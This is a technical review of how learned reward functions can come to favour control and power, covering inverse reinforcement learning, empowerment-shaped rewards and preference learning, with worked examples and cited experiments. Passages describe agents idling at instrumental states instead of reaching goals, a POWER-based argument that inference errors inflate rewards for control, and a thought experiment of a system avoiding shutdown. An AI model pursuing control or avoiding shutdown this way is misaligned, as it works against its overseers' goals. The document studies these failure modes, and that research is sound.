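Behavioral foundation models learn their features from the dynamics alone, without practice rewards. Given a reward function at test time, the usual model finds the weights that predict its rewards with the smallest average squared error over a set of sample states. It then retrieves the policy for those weights without further training.

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that this step can discard part of the task. In the worst case, the reward is orthogonal to every feature, and the regression returns zero. They tested four existing models on 64 tasks, from moving a point through a maze to controlling a simulated humanoid. Using a few dozen episodes of true rewards to search among the policies the models had already learned improved performance by 10–40%. Longer searches guided by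 the true reward also did better than searches guided by the model's reconstruction of it. So the models had often learned better policies than the ones the regression selected, and part of the shortfall in performance came from the reconstructed reward.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the loss to the regression. It minimizes the error over all sample states, so it can fit many ordinary states well but predict rewards poorly for the few that matter most. The paper's alternative, BLS, starts from the least-squares weights and then widens the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states. The table gives average success rates on nine navigation and manipulation tasks, with sensor readings as input.

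| Features | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% |
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% |

(ICVF learns features from predictions about reaching goals, and TD-JEPA learns them by predicting its own future features.)

The earlier gains don't carry over to every benchmark. On these tasks, the two adaptation methods of Sikchi and colleagues averaged 27.7% and 20.8% over the five kinds of features after 20 episodes, worse than the 28.7% for plain least squares.

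Adding features widens the span but doesn't guarantee a more useful estimate. Tu and colleagues varied the number of HILP features on one maze task, keeping the number of reward samples fixed. Least squares succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features but 9.2% with 500, while BLS stayed between about 80% and 88% at every size from 25 to 1,000.

Their theory explains why success rates reveal little about a preference for control. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the reconstructed one, and let M and M̂ be the visit counts of the optimal policies for each. Because the second policy is optimal for r̂, it earns at least as much r̂ as the first policy does. The true reward it gives up is therefore at most the sum over states of (M̂ − M)(r̂ − r), which gives the bound

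loss ≤ (total difference in visits) × (largest error in the reward).

The loss is zero if the visits match, no matter how wrong the reward is. With the journey features above, a demonstrator that likes both rooms appears to like the hub twice as much as either room. But the journeys to the rooms are still worth 1 and the journey to the closet 0, so performance on a benchmark in the original environment would be perfect.

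### Inferring a task from demonstrations

The tests above gave the model a reward function or reward samples. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) studies forward-backward models that receive only demonstrations, four per task. Inference searches for the weight vector z whose policy best matches the demonstrator's actions. The search starts from the average of B over the states the demonstrator visited.

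That starting point amounts to a guess about the reward. In a forward-backward model, the weight vector for a reward r is the average of B(s)r(s) over the training data. The starting point equals this average when

r(s) = (share of the demonstrator's time in s) / (share of the training data from s).

So the initial guess rewards every state the demonstrator passes through, and the reward is larger for states that are rare in the training data. In the two-step example, a demonstrator that always goes to room A spends half its time there and half in the hub. If the training data come from an agent that acts at random, a quarter of them are from the hub and an eighth from room A, so the initial rewards are 2 for the hub and 4 for room A. If the data cover the four states evenly, both rewards are 2. Exploration methods that seek out unfamiliar states, such as the one that produced most of Agrawal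 and colleagues' data, should bring the data closer to even coverage.

Matching the demonstrator's actions may not correct this, because those actions don't identify how reward is split between the hub and room A. The hub gets credit here because it lies on the route, not because it has two doors, so a corridor with one exit would get just as much. In environments where most routes run through well-connected states, it would be hard to tell whether a state got credit for being on the route or for being well connected.

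Agrawal and colleagues studied a different problem, that the environment may change after training. They prove that if each transition distribution changes by at most ε, the distribution of states a policy visits can change by up to γε/(1 − γ). A 1% change in the transitions can shift visits by up to 9% at γ = 0.9, and by up to 99% at γ = 0.99. They tested three simulated robots on 60 combinations of task, training data and type of physical change (gravity, body mass, friction, ground stiffness, or the strength and range of the joints). The standard method usually lost performance fastest as the changes grew.

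The remedy chooses z to match the demonstrator's actions under the worst plausible change in the states it visits. The simpler version takes about 5 minutes per task and the more accurate one about 10, compared with 1 minute for the standard method and more than 5 hours for earlier robust methods that train on each task separately. Neither version retrains the features or policies, so even the policy for the right reward would be out of date in a changed environment. Failure there isn't by itself evidence of a tilted reward. Checking whether an inferred reward assigns value to the hub would require training a new policy after adding the bench.

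### A reward for exploring, set by hand

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a prior that does shift the mean, but toward gathering information rather than control. It considers demonstrators that know something the learner doesn't. In its main example, one door hides gold (a reward of 10) and another hides a tiger (a reward of −100). The demonstrator knows where the gold is and opens that door at once. Without that knowledge, the learner would do better to listen first (a reward of −1), but no demonstration shows anyone listening.

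Their method, BIG, begins with Bayesian IRL on successor features, using a normal prior on the weights with mean w₀. It finds the most probable weights by repeated small steps, each in the direction

(a positive constant) × [ψ(s, a) − average of ψ over the model's actions] − (w − w₀)/ς²,

where ς² sets the strength of the prior. This formula shows how a prior mean survives. Along the unidentified direction in the two-step example, every available action in a given state has the same successor features, so the bracket contributes nothing. The only remaining term pulls the weights back to w₀.

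BIG then replaces the inferred rewards of selected exploration states, here the two listening states, with a chosen fraction k of the maximum reward. Vuorio and colleagues tested different average values of k, with ten training runs for each. As the average approached 1, the agent listened longer and found the gold more often. At exactly 1, the agent never stopped listening. Listening is useful only until the agent knows where the tiger is, but the reward for it continues afterward. A permanent reward for the hub's option value would have the same flaw.

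The designers chose the exploration states by hand, so BIG isn't a controllability prior. It would become one if a program selected those states by empowerment. Demonstrations couldn't correct the result, because the chosen reward replaces the inferred one rather than combining with it.

### Empowerment inside adversarial IRL

Adversarial IRL trains a policy and a discriminator against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy, and the policy learns to produce steps that look like the demonstrator's. In AIRL, the version that Qureshi and colleagues build on, the discriminator has the form

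D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

After training, r is the inferred reward. h is a freely learned shaping potential, so it can account for differences in value that don't belong in the reward.

Qureshi and colleagues' method, EAIRL, changes two things. The reward depends on the action as well as the state, and an estimate of one-step empowerment, Φ, replaces the free potential:

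f = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each training round starts by running the current policy. An inverse model, similar to Mohamed and Rezende's decoder, is trained to predict the policy's actions, and Φ is fitted so that log π(a | s) + Φ(s) matches the inverse model's log probability. The method then updates r through the discriminator, and finally updates the policy. Only the discriminator is trained on the demonstrations, so Φ reflects the policy's interaction with the environment rather than the demonstrator's preferences.

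Potential shaping normally adds a potential to a reward that someone has already chosen. EAIRL fixes the potential and fits the reward around it, which has a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the policy visits states as often as the demonstrator does. The best possible discriminator then has exp(f) equal to the demonstrator's action probability π_E(a | s). Solving for the reward gives

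r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)].

The extracted reward includes the current state's empowerment minus the next state's. This is Cao and colleagues' formula with v, the demonstrator's value function, set equal to the empowerment Φ. At this optimum, EAIRL therefore resolves the whole ambiguity by assuming that each state's value to the demonstrator equals its empowerment.

The next table shows this calculation for a demonstrator that goes to the hub 95% of the time and then picks room A 73% of the time, with γ = 0.9. Empowerment is 0.69 nats (1 bit) at the start and the hub, and 0 elsewhere.

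| Step | Log probability | Empowerment here | Minus 0.9 × empowerment there | Extracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to hub | −0.05 | 0.69 | −0.62 | 0.02 |
| Start to closet | −3.05 | 0.69 | 0 | −2.36 |
| Hub to room A | −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Hub to room B | −1.31 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.62 |

These rewards reproduce the demonstrator's behavior exactly in the original environment, because the penalty for entering the hub cancels the bonus for acting there one step later. But they imply that being in the hub is worth 0.69 and being in room A is worth 0, the same as the closet, even though the demonstrator usually went to room A.

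The policy has a different objective from the extracted reward. According to Qureshi and colleagues' derivation, the policy maximizes

r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) + a term for randomness,

so training pays it for the empowerment of the next state, which the reward had subtracted. Substituting the formula for r leaves log π_E(a | s) + Φ(s). The policy earns a bonus for every empowered state it passes through, on top of imitating the demonstrator. In the hub example, this would raise the probability of going to the hub from 95% to about 97%, before the discriminator reacted to the extra visits. Someone who kept the trained policy would get an agent with a slight extra pull toward control, while someone who kept only the reward and stayed in the same environment would not.

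The size of this bonus is less certain than the formula suggests. It comes from a penalty on the absolute gap between the inverse model's log probability and log π(a | s) + Φ(s), and the derivation assumes that the gap is positive. If the gap were negative, the objective would be r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − 2Φ(s). If training reduced the gap to zero, only ordinary potential shaping would remain, and empowerment wouldn't affect the optimal policy.

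### Moving the reward to a new environment

A reward that depends only on the state and action does not change when an action starts leading somewhere else. Suppose that during the demonstrations, turning left at the start led to the hub and turning right led to the closet, and that someone then swaps the two corridors. The extracted reward is still 0.02 for turning left and −2.36 for turning right, so an agent that maximizes it turns left and ends up in the closet, which the demonstrator avoided.

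The empowerment terms also keep their old values. Suppose the door to room A becomes a revolving door that returns the agent to the hub. The agent collects 0.38 on each pass, but it incurred the penalty for entering the hub only once, on the step from the start. Going around forever is worth 3.8, and leaving for room B is worth −0.62, so the agent stays. Without the empowerment terms, each pass would be worth −0.31, for a total of −3.1, and leaving would be worth −1.31, so the agent would leave. In this case, the method has turned the hub's former usefulness into a terminal reward for being there.

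Qureshi and colleagues tested transfer in two settings. In one, a point moved through a maze to a goal, and they then moved the opening in the central wall from the left to the right. In the other, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run forward and then lost the use of its two front legs. In both, they trained a new policy from scratch on the inferred reward in the changed environment. The scores are averages of the true reward over five runs.

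| | Maze | Crippled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | −4.98 | 432.66 |
| EAIRL | −7.01 | 348.43 |
| AIRL, reward on states only | −8.07 | 175.51 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −19.28 | 46.12 |

The last row fits the argument about stale action rewards, since AIRL did much worse once its reward could depend on actions. But EAIRL did best, even though its reward also depends on actions. The formula for r holds only for a perfect discriminator and matching visits, and trained networks may be far from both. Qureshi and colleagues attribute EAIRL's result to the empowerment bonus, which they say keeps the policy from settling too early on a narrow imitation of the demonstrations. That would give the discriminator more varied behavior to learn from. They also argue that states alone aren't enough for the ant, because its true reward penalizes large forces, and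 without that penalty it moved so aggressively that it sometimes flipped over.

These scores don't measure a preference for control. Such a preference was unlikely to show up in the maze, because a point that can be pushed in any direction should have nearly the same one-step empowerment everywhere except beside a wall. If Φ is almost constant, adding and subtracting it changes the reward very little. The ant experiment might have been more informative, but it recorded only how well the ant ran. An inferred reward that included some extra reward for control could still score well if pursuing control didn't slow the agent down.

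Yoo and Seo (2022), in *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend EAIRL to demonstrations made up of several unlabeled subtasks, such as gripping a block and then lifting it. Their method, SEAIRL, infers a subtask c at each step and makes the reward, the policy and empowerment all depend on it:

f = r(s, a, c) + γΦ(s′, c′) − Φ(s, c).

The same derivation applies within each subtask, so with an ideal discriminator the reward would again include the empowerment of the next situation with a minus sign. A subtask that gives the robot many options, such as holding a block it could move anywhere, would then get a higher value than one that gives it few.

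SEAIRL picked up and placed a block in 97% of attempts, compared with 82% for EAIRL. Across ten robot-arm tasks, SEAIRL succeeded 82% of the time and EAIRL 43%. After learning from five tasks and moving to five related ones, SEAIRL succeeded 98% of the time. On two simpler walking and hopping tasks, it did about as well as the older methods. Yoo and Seo credit the improvement to rewards that are on a comparable scale across subtasks. Like Qureshi and colleagues, they measured returns and success rates but did not test whether the inferred reward favored states that offer more control than the task required.

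## When the model of the demonstrator causes the bias

A flat prior doesn't rule out a bias toward control. The learner also needs a model of the demonstrator, and if that model is wrong about how reward affects behavior, that error carries over to the inferred reward. States that give control have unusually high value and unusually many options, so mistakes about how demonstrators respond to value or to options affect these states most. To isolate the effect of these mistakes, most of the hub calculations below assume that the learner already knows the rewards of room B and the closet. This fixes the unidentified direction, so a learner with the right demonstrator model would recover the hub's true reward.

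### Reward confused with value

Many systems learn rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person picks the better of two short clips of behavior, and the learner looks for a reward function that gives higher totals to the chosen clips. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when people judge a clip partly by where it leads. The learner may then give a high reward to a state that people value only as a step toward something else.

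They call this conflation of reward and value. An inferred reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the optimal value V* if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it is a mixture of the two:

c r̂ + k = (1 − δ) r + δ V*, with c > 0 and 0 < δ ≤ 1.

The number δ is the degree of conflation. V* here is a relative value, the expected total of future rewards above the long-run average.

Their example has three states in a cycle. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and arrives at the instrumental goal. There it can stay, or move on to the terminal goal, which leads back to the common state. The rewards are 0, −1 and M, where M is large. The best policy always moves on. The worst one stays at the instrumental goal forever, for an average reward of −1. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the numbers are:

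| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Relative value, with the common state set to 0 | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Inferred reward with δ = 0.15 | 0 | 1.66 | 19.8 |

Under the inferred reward, staying at the instrumental goal gives 1.66 per step and going around the cycle gives 1.26, so the agent stays. Its true average reward is then −1, although it could have been 1.12. The agent makes this mistake whenever δ is above 0.13. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a δ of just over 0.002 is enough. More generally, Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the policy that maximizes the inferred reward has a true average reward of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. This happens because the agent can be at the instrumental goal on every step but only rarely at the terminal goal, even though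 the terminal goal gives far more reward per visit.

They also prove that standard preference learning can produce complete conflation. The usual model assumes that people compare the total rewards within the two clips. Suppose people instead add the value of the state where each clip ends, because they anticipate what will happen next. If both clips show a single step from the same starting state, everything cancels except the values of the two end states. The learner fits the difference between those values as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, it returns the value function plus a constant as the reward function. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, this leads to the worst policy for any M above 1.08.

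### Why the error favors states that give control

Suppose room A in the hub example contains a single meal with a reward of 1, and an agent that has eaten it moves to the closet permanently. The hub has a bench, γ is 0.9, and the person making the comparisons cares only about the meal. The value of room A is 1, the value of the hub is 0.9, and room B and the closet are worth 0. A learner that returns these values as rewards produces an agent that stays on the bench, because staying there forever is worth 9 and going to the meal is worth 1.8. With partial conflation, the agent stays on the bench if δ is above 1/9.

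If room A paid 1 at every step instead, complete conflation would give the hub a reward of 9 and room A a reward of 10. The agent would still go to room A, since it could collect the higher reward there forever. So conflation does the most damage when the goal is brief and the means to it are lasting. This is often true of control, because an agent can keep money or a central position for a long time but spends the money or leaves the position to get what it wants.

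Control also raises value for many different goals, and a learner that confuses value with reward treats this instrumental advantage as a terminal one. A learner that fully conflates the two overestimates a state's reward by V*(s) − R(s). Averaged over many possible reward functions, this error is POWER multiplied by γ/(1 − γ). With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, a learner that made this mistake about many different people would overestimate the hub's reward by 6 on average, and the rewards of the closet and the two rooms by 4.5 each. The hub's extra 1.5 comes from the conflation, not the prior, and is larger than the whole range of the true rewards.

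For a single person with a known goal, a corridor to room A would again receive as much credit as the hub. The hub receives more only when credit is averaged over people with different goals.

Marklund and colleagues find signs of conflation in Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in which agents learned from inferred rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key, which ends the level, but the trained agent stays at the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, it moves left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding and keeps collecting inferred reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumps and misses, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate error, a reward for almost catching the suspect. Both games fit the pattern of a goal the agent can reach once and a nearby state it can occupy indefinitely. But the top of a ladder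 offers few options, so the games are evidence that learners can mistake means for ends, and only indirect evidence about control.

The same argument suggests an unusual reason a system might not shut down. The standard worry is that a system will stay on because it can't achieve its goals once it is off. Marklund and colleagues imagine a person whose goal is for the system to shut down. If the learner rewards steps toward shutdown, the system may keep running to keep taking those steps. This is a thought experiment, and they have no data on it.

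The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work. They expect their definition to be too strict for real settings, where an inferred reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They also note that comparisons of longer clips would give some combination of reward and value instead of the value function itself.

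Mistaking the advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), for the reward is a closely related error, but it is harmless in theory. Every optimal action earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the optimal policies don't change and an agent gains nothing by waiting at the hub. However, Marklund and colleagues note that agents trained on learned approximations of the advantage did poorly in tests by Knox and colleagues in 2024.

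### The same error in inverse reinforcement learning

IRL avoids the simplest form of this error because its likelihood uses Q-values, which already include future rewards. But the learner has to assume how far ahead the demonstrator plans. If the assumed horizon is too short, the model leaves out some of the future reward that drew the demonstrator to the hub, and the learner compensates by assigning extra reward to the hub itself.

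Take the demonstrator that wants only room A, with a true discount factor of 0.9, and suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of g. It knows that room B and the closet have no reward, and it has seen enough behavior to work out both gaps in Q exactly. Solving for the other rewards gives

R(H) / R(A) = (0.9 − g) / (1 − g).

If g is 0.9, the learner correctly gives the hub no reward. If g is 0.8, it gives the hub half as much reward as room A, and if g is 0.5, 80% as much. Overestimating the demonstrator's patience makes the hub's inferred reward negative. At g = 0.99, the learner infers a penalty at the hub nine times as large as the reward in room A.

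Skalse and Abate prove that this sensitivity is general. If potential shaping doesn't change a demonstrator model's predictions, as is true of all three standard models, then using the wrong discount factor removes any guarantee of recovering even the right optimal policies, except in environments where actions make no difference. They also find that mild errors in the discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In the hub example, the error favors control when the learner underestimates the demonstrator's patience.

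### Randomness that looks like a taste for options

The maximum-entropy demonstrator trades some reward for randomness, and it can only act randomly where it has a choice. It therefore tends to go where it will have more choices, even if no state has any reward.

To see how strong this tendency is, take the two-step version of the hub example with all rewards at 0, no discounting, and a weight of 1 on randomness. The value of a state to this demonstrator, called its soft value, satisfies

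V(s) = log Σ_a exp(V(s′)),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to and V is 0 at the end of the episode. Writing N(s) for exp(V(s)) turns this into

N(s) = Σ_a N(s′), with N = 1 at the end.

This is the rule for counting paths, so the soft value of a state s is the logarithm of N(s), the number of ways to continue from it. The hub has two continuations and the closet has one. The demonstrator picks each action with probability N(s′)/N(s), so it goes to the hub with probability 2/3. Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels every N except the first, so all three paths from the start are equally likely. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) proves more generally that, whenever the maximum entropy is finite, a policy that maximizes the entropy of the decision process also maximizes the entropy of its paths.

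The result of 2/3 matches the baseline for optimal agents with random rewards, but the explanation is different. In the baseline, 2/3 was the share of agents that had a reason to visit one of the rooms, whereas here it is the share of trips on which a single agent with no particular goal goes to the hub.

A learner that uses this model expects the demonstrator to visit the hub sometimes even without a reward, so it infers less reward there than a learner with the Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model applies randomness to optimal Q-values, which ignore how many good options come later. If all rewards are 0, it predicts that the demonstrator will go to the hub half the time. The next table shows the reward each learner would infer for the hub if it knew that the rooms and the closet had no reward. In the last two columns, the agent has several actions in the closet that all leave it there.

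| Trips that go to the hub | Boltzmann | Maximum entropy | Maximum entropy, 2 actions in the closet | Maximum entropy, 16 actions in the closet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | 2.08 |
| 67% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.25 | 2.94 | 5.02 |

The first two models' estimates always differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the demonstrator goes to the hub on between half and two-thirds of its trips, the Boltzmann learner infers that the demonstrator likes the hub, while the maximum-entropy learner infers that the demonstrator dislikes it.

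When the options are equally good and each leads somewhere different, the maximum-entropy model subtracts the state's one-step empowerment, measured in nats. The model can therefore offset some of the tilt from an empowerment prior. The offset is smaller when one option is clearly better. In the earlier two-step example, where room A was worth 1 more than room B, the model subtracts only 0.31. This lowers the hub's estimate under a neutral prior from 0.45 to 0.40 and raises the prior bonus the hub needs to overtake room A from 0.30 to 0.33.

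The last two columns show that the model's predictions depend on the number of actions, not on control. A single redundant action in the closet, such as sitting instead of standing, removes the effect. With the panel of four light switches, the agent has 16 actions in the closet, and the model predicts that an indifferent demonstrator will go to the hub only one time in nine. If the demonstrator goes there half the time, the learner infers that the demonstrator strongly likes the hub. Path counting, unlike empowerment, treats sitting and standing as two options even if they have the same result.

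The model's tendency toward options can also outweigh a small reward. Suppose the closet pays 0.25 per step and everything else pays nothing. Going to the closet is better by 0.5, but the maximum-entropy demonstrator still goes to the hub 55% of the time. Skalse and Abate point out that maximum-entropy demonstrators may prefer a suboptimal action, which a Boltzmann demonstrator never does. They prove that to guarantee the learned reward ranks all policies correctly, each model can have the wrong randomness parameter but no other error. A learner that applies one model to a demonstrator of the other kind therefore has no guarantee of a correct ranking, even with unlimited data and in the original environment.

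### Does the demonstrator want options, or is it only noisy?

The same behavior can be interpreted in two ways. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) interprets the entropy bonus as an option premium, the extra value of choosing for oneself over having the same lottery imposed. He derives it from axioms about rational choice, one of which requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. Together, the axioms make the premium equal to the policy's entropy divided by β. It is large when several actions are about equally good and close to zero when one is much better. Pitis treats the choice between the soft and ordinary Bellman equations as a decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose.

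On this reading, a maximum-entropy demonstrator does prefer to keep its options open, but the learner attributes that preference to the demonstrator model and leaves it out of the reward. An ordinary planner that maximizes the inferred reward therefore lacks the preference, while one that also maximizes entropy has it again. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes agents that have no external reward and only maximize the entropy of their future paths. They give more weight to actions that lead to states with many further actions, and almost none to an action if everything after it leads to an absorbing state. A maximum-entropy learner that watched the version that counts only actions would correctly predict its behavior but infer that it had no preferences.

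One study suggests that people don't count paths in this way. In a deterministic environment, the maximum-entropy model makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this by asking people to choose a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of people went left. Another group saw the same choice with two more routes on the right, similar to the first. The maximum-entropy model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. The paper's alternative model, LESS, which divides each route's weight by the number of similar routes, predicted 47.5%.

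A path-counting learner would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the second group. Because so many people went left, it would have inferred that the left route was worth 0.73 more than each route on the right, although the first group slightly preferred the right. Such a learner is biased against the side with more options. If people regard the hub's two rooms as variants of one option, the maximum-entropy learner will underestimate the hub's reward for the same reason. However, the second group had only 37 people, and Bobu and colleagues call their data simplistic.

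Bobu and colleagues also found that the path-counting model learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives. Routes through a well-connected area would often have many similar alternatives, so the inference would depend more on the prior. But correcting for similarity doesn't always help. In their simulations, each model gave the most accurate inferences when the demonstrators behaved as it assumed.

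Pitis illustrates the same weakness with a language model that chooses among 11 equally good responses, 10 of which are paraphrases. The Boltzmann rule gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability together. He recommends grouping similar actions first and then choosing within a group. In the hub example, the learner would have to decide whether the two rooms are similar, which again requires knowing something about the demonstrator's preferences.

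### Inferring a reward from a single state

A learner may have no demonstrations at all and still draw conclusions from the state in which people have left their surroundings. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that the people there don't want to break it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It assumes that a person, Alice, acted as a maximum-entropy demonstrator for T steps before the robot arrived. The likelihood of the observed state s₀ adds up every history that could have produced it:

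p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories of T steps that end in s₀.

The weights θ apply to features that the designers choose by hand. The algorithm starts with some weights, computes each history's probability under them, and then adjusts the weights as ordinary maximum-entropy IRL would if it had observed those histories. A normal prior keeps the weights small. Shah and colleagues assume the learner has access to the dynamics, since otherwise it couldn't distinguish what Alice had done from what would have happened anyway.

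The method worked in most of their small grid environments, but some of the weights were spurious:

- **Carpets.** Alice walked to a door without breaking a vase. RLSP inferred a penalty for broken vases, and also a small reward for standing on carpets, because most routes to that door crossed them.
- **Apples.** The basket held two apples and had been empty at the start. RLSP inferred a reward for apples in the basket, a penalty for apples on trees, and a small reward for carrying an apple.
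- **Batteries.** A toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, because the evidence hardly distinguishes the two.

The robot assigned some of the value of an end to the carpets and the carried apples, which were only means to it. It still did what Alice wanted in all three cases, so testing its behavior in these environments would not have revealed the errors.

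The hub example shows where such weights come from. Suppose the robot finds Alice in room A and knows that she left the start two steps ago. If all rewards begin at 0, the first adjustment raises the reward of room A by 2/3 of a unit and that of the hub by 1/3. The hub gets half as much credit as the room because every history that ends in room A passes through it. Now suppose the robot doesn't know where Alice started and considers all five states equally likely. She may have been in room A all along, or she may have started at the hub, in which case she didn't choose to be there. The hub now gets only 2/13 as much credit as room A.

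Shah and colleagues saw the same change in the carpet example. When they replaced the known starting point with a uniform distribution, the reward for carpets became a penalty close to zero. The uncertainty also led the robot to avoid a vase far from Alice's route, because RLSP now considered routes that would have passed it. With a known starting point, RLSP had no evidence about that vase, and the robot broke it.

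The assumed length of Alice's plan matters more for control. In this likelihood, her planning horizon ends at the moment of observation. If the robot arrives while she is at the hub, one step into a two-step trip to room A, a learner that assumes a one-step plan compares only the hub with the closet. It leaves out the rooms, so it attributes her choice entirely to the hub being better than the closet. Snapshots often show people partway through a plan, with money saved or tools laid out. Shah and colleagues found that RLSP performed worse when it assumed a shorter horizon than Alice had, and they warn that missing part of a long plan could lead to bad rewards. When the assumed horizon was too long, the learner inferred from two apples collected in 100 steps that Alice didn't care much about apples.

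The experiments also included a robot that protected reachability directly, by penalizing any loss of states it could otherwise reach. It avoided the vase, but it didn't harvest apples. When its instructions didn't mention the train, it let the train stop rather than use a battery, because using a battery is irreversible. A fixed preference for keeping options open treats the options Alice wanted to use up the same as the ones she wanted to keep. RLSP could often tell them apart, despite its spurious weights.

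In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the method to simulated robots, where listing every history is impossible. Their version, Deep RLSP, first trains a network to learn features, and trains separate networks to predict the previous action and the previous state. It simulates backward from the observed state, then forward again under the current reward, and adjusts the reward's weights until the two sets of trajectories have the same features. They kept the reward linear in these features because a single state contains too little information to learn a more flexible reward, which might reward only that exact state.

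"Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past" compares Deep RLSP with a much simpler method that ignores the past and rewards similarity to the observed states. The table gives average returns when each method was given ten states from a well-trained agent.

| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Similarity to observed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
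| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 |

The similarity method did surprisingly well at running, where each moment of the task looks much like the goal. It assumes the demonstrator wants to be wherever it is observed, so an agent observed at the hub would appear to want to be there. Simulating the past clearly helped with harder skills. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well, while the similarity method did not come close. None of these tasks separates a means from an end the way the apples environment did, so we can't tell from the scores whether Deep RLSP still assigns spurious weights. It also no longer uses information about where the demonstrator started, which affected those weights in the grid environments.

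### Demonstrators with wrong beliefs

A demonstrator may also be wrong about its environment. Suppose the door from the hub to room A is locked, and the learner knows this but the demonstrator doesn't. The demonstrator goes to the hub and pushes the door. In the two-step example, it values pushing the door 1 more than entering room B, because it expects to reach room A. A learner that assumes the demonstrator knows the dynamics interprets the push as a choice to stay in the hub. It therefore infers that the hub is worth 1 more than room B, wrongly attributing the demonstrator's entire preference for room A to the hub.

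The error can also go the other way. A demonstrator that wants room A but believes the hub is a dead end has no reason to enter the hub. A learner whose model includes the doors would interpret this behavior as a dislike of the hub or the rooms.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics before inferring its reward. They first observe the demonstrator on tasks with known rewards and look for the dynamics under which its actions would make sense. They then use those dynamics in maximum-entropy IRL on a new task. In a simulated grid with a misinformed demonstrator, this method recovered accurate rewards, while standard IRL did not. Estimating the beliefs and the reward together worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

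They also had 12 people play *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft with small thrusters. The players often crashed, and their actions made more sense under a slower version of the game than under the real one. When software translated their inputs into actions that had the effect the players seemed to expect, they landed more often and crashed less. So people act on wrong beliefs about dynamics, at least in an unfamiliar game, and an observer can estimate those beliefs well enough to help them.

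The method depends on having several tasks with known rewards. With only one, the learner can explain any action by supposing that the demonstrator expected it to lead straight to the goal. Without any such tasks, the learner has little protection against even small mistakes about the demonstrator's beliefs. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner and the demonstrator assume even slightly different transition probabilities, none of the standard models of the demonstrator guarantees a reward with the right optimal policies.

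## Whether a preference for control is a mistake

So far, any reward for the hub has counted as an error because the demonstrator wanted only room A. But some people may actually like having options, and a learner that gives the hub no reward would be wrong about them.

Suppose a learner observes many people whose reward for the hub averages m and whose other rewards average 0. In the two-step example, a learner whose prior expects a reward of h at the hub will misjudge the hub by

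9/11 · (h − m)

on average. If m is 0.2, the neutral prior underestimates the hub's reward by 0.16, and a prior with h = 1 overestimates it by 0.65. A controllability prior is therefore unbiased when h equals m, and the neutral prior is biased against control whenever m is positive. The environment's dynamics can't tell a designer what m is. That takes evidence about people.

### Do people value control for its own sake?

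People usually get better results when they make their own decisions, so a preference for deciding may be purely instrumental. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to rule this out. One subject, the principal, could keep the right to run a project or delegate it to another subject, the agent. Whoever held the right chose how much costly effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which they would delegate. At that level, the principal should be indifferent between keeping the right and delegating it.

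Each of the two choices amounts to a lottery over payoffs. In the second part of the experiment, the same subjects priced each lottery with no decision attached. If they cared only about payoffs, the two prices would match. If a principal instead priced the delegation lottery at 70 and the lottery from keeping control at 60, that principal had asked for 10 extra to give up the decision. Bartling and colleagues found that most subjects wanted such compensation. The difference between the two prices is similar to Pitis's option premium.

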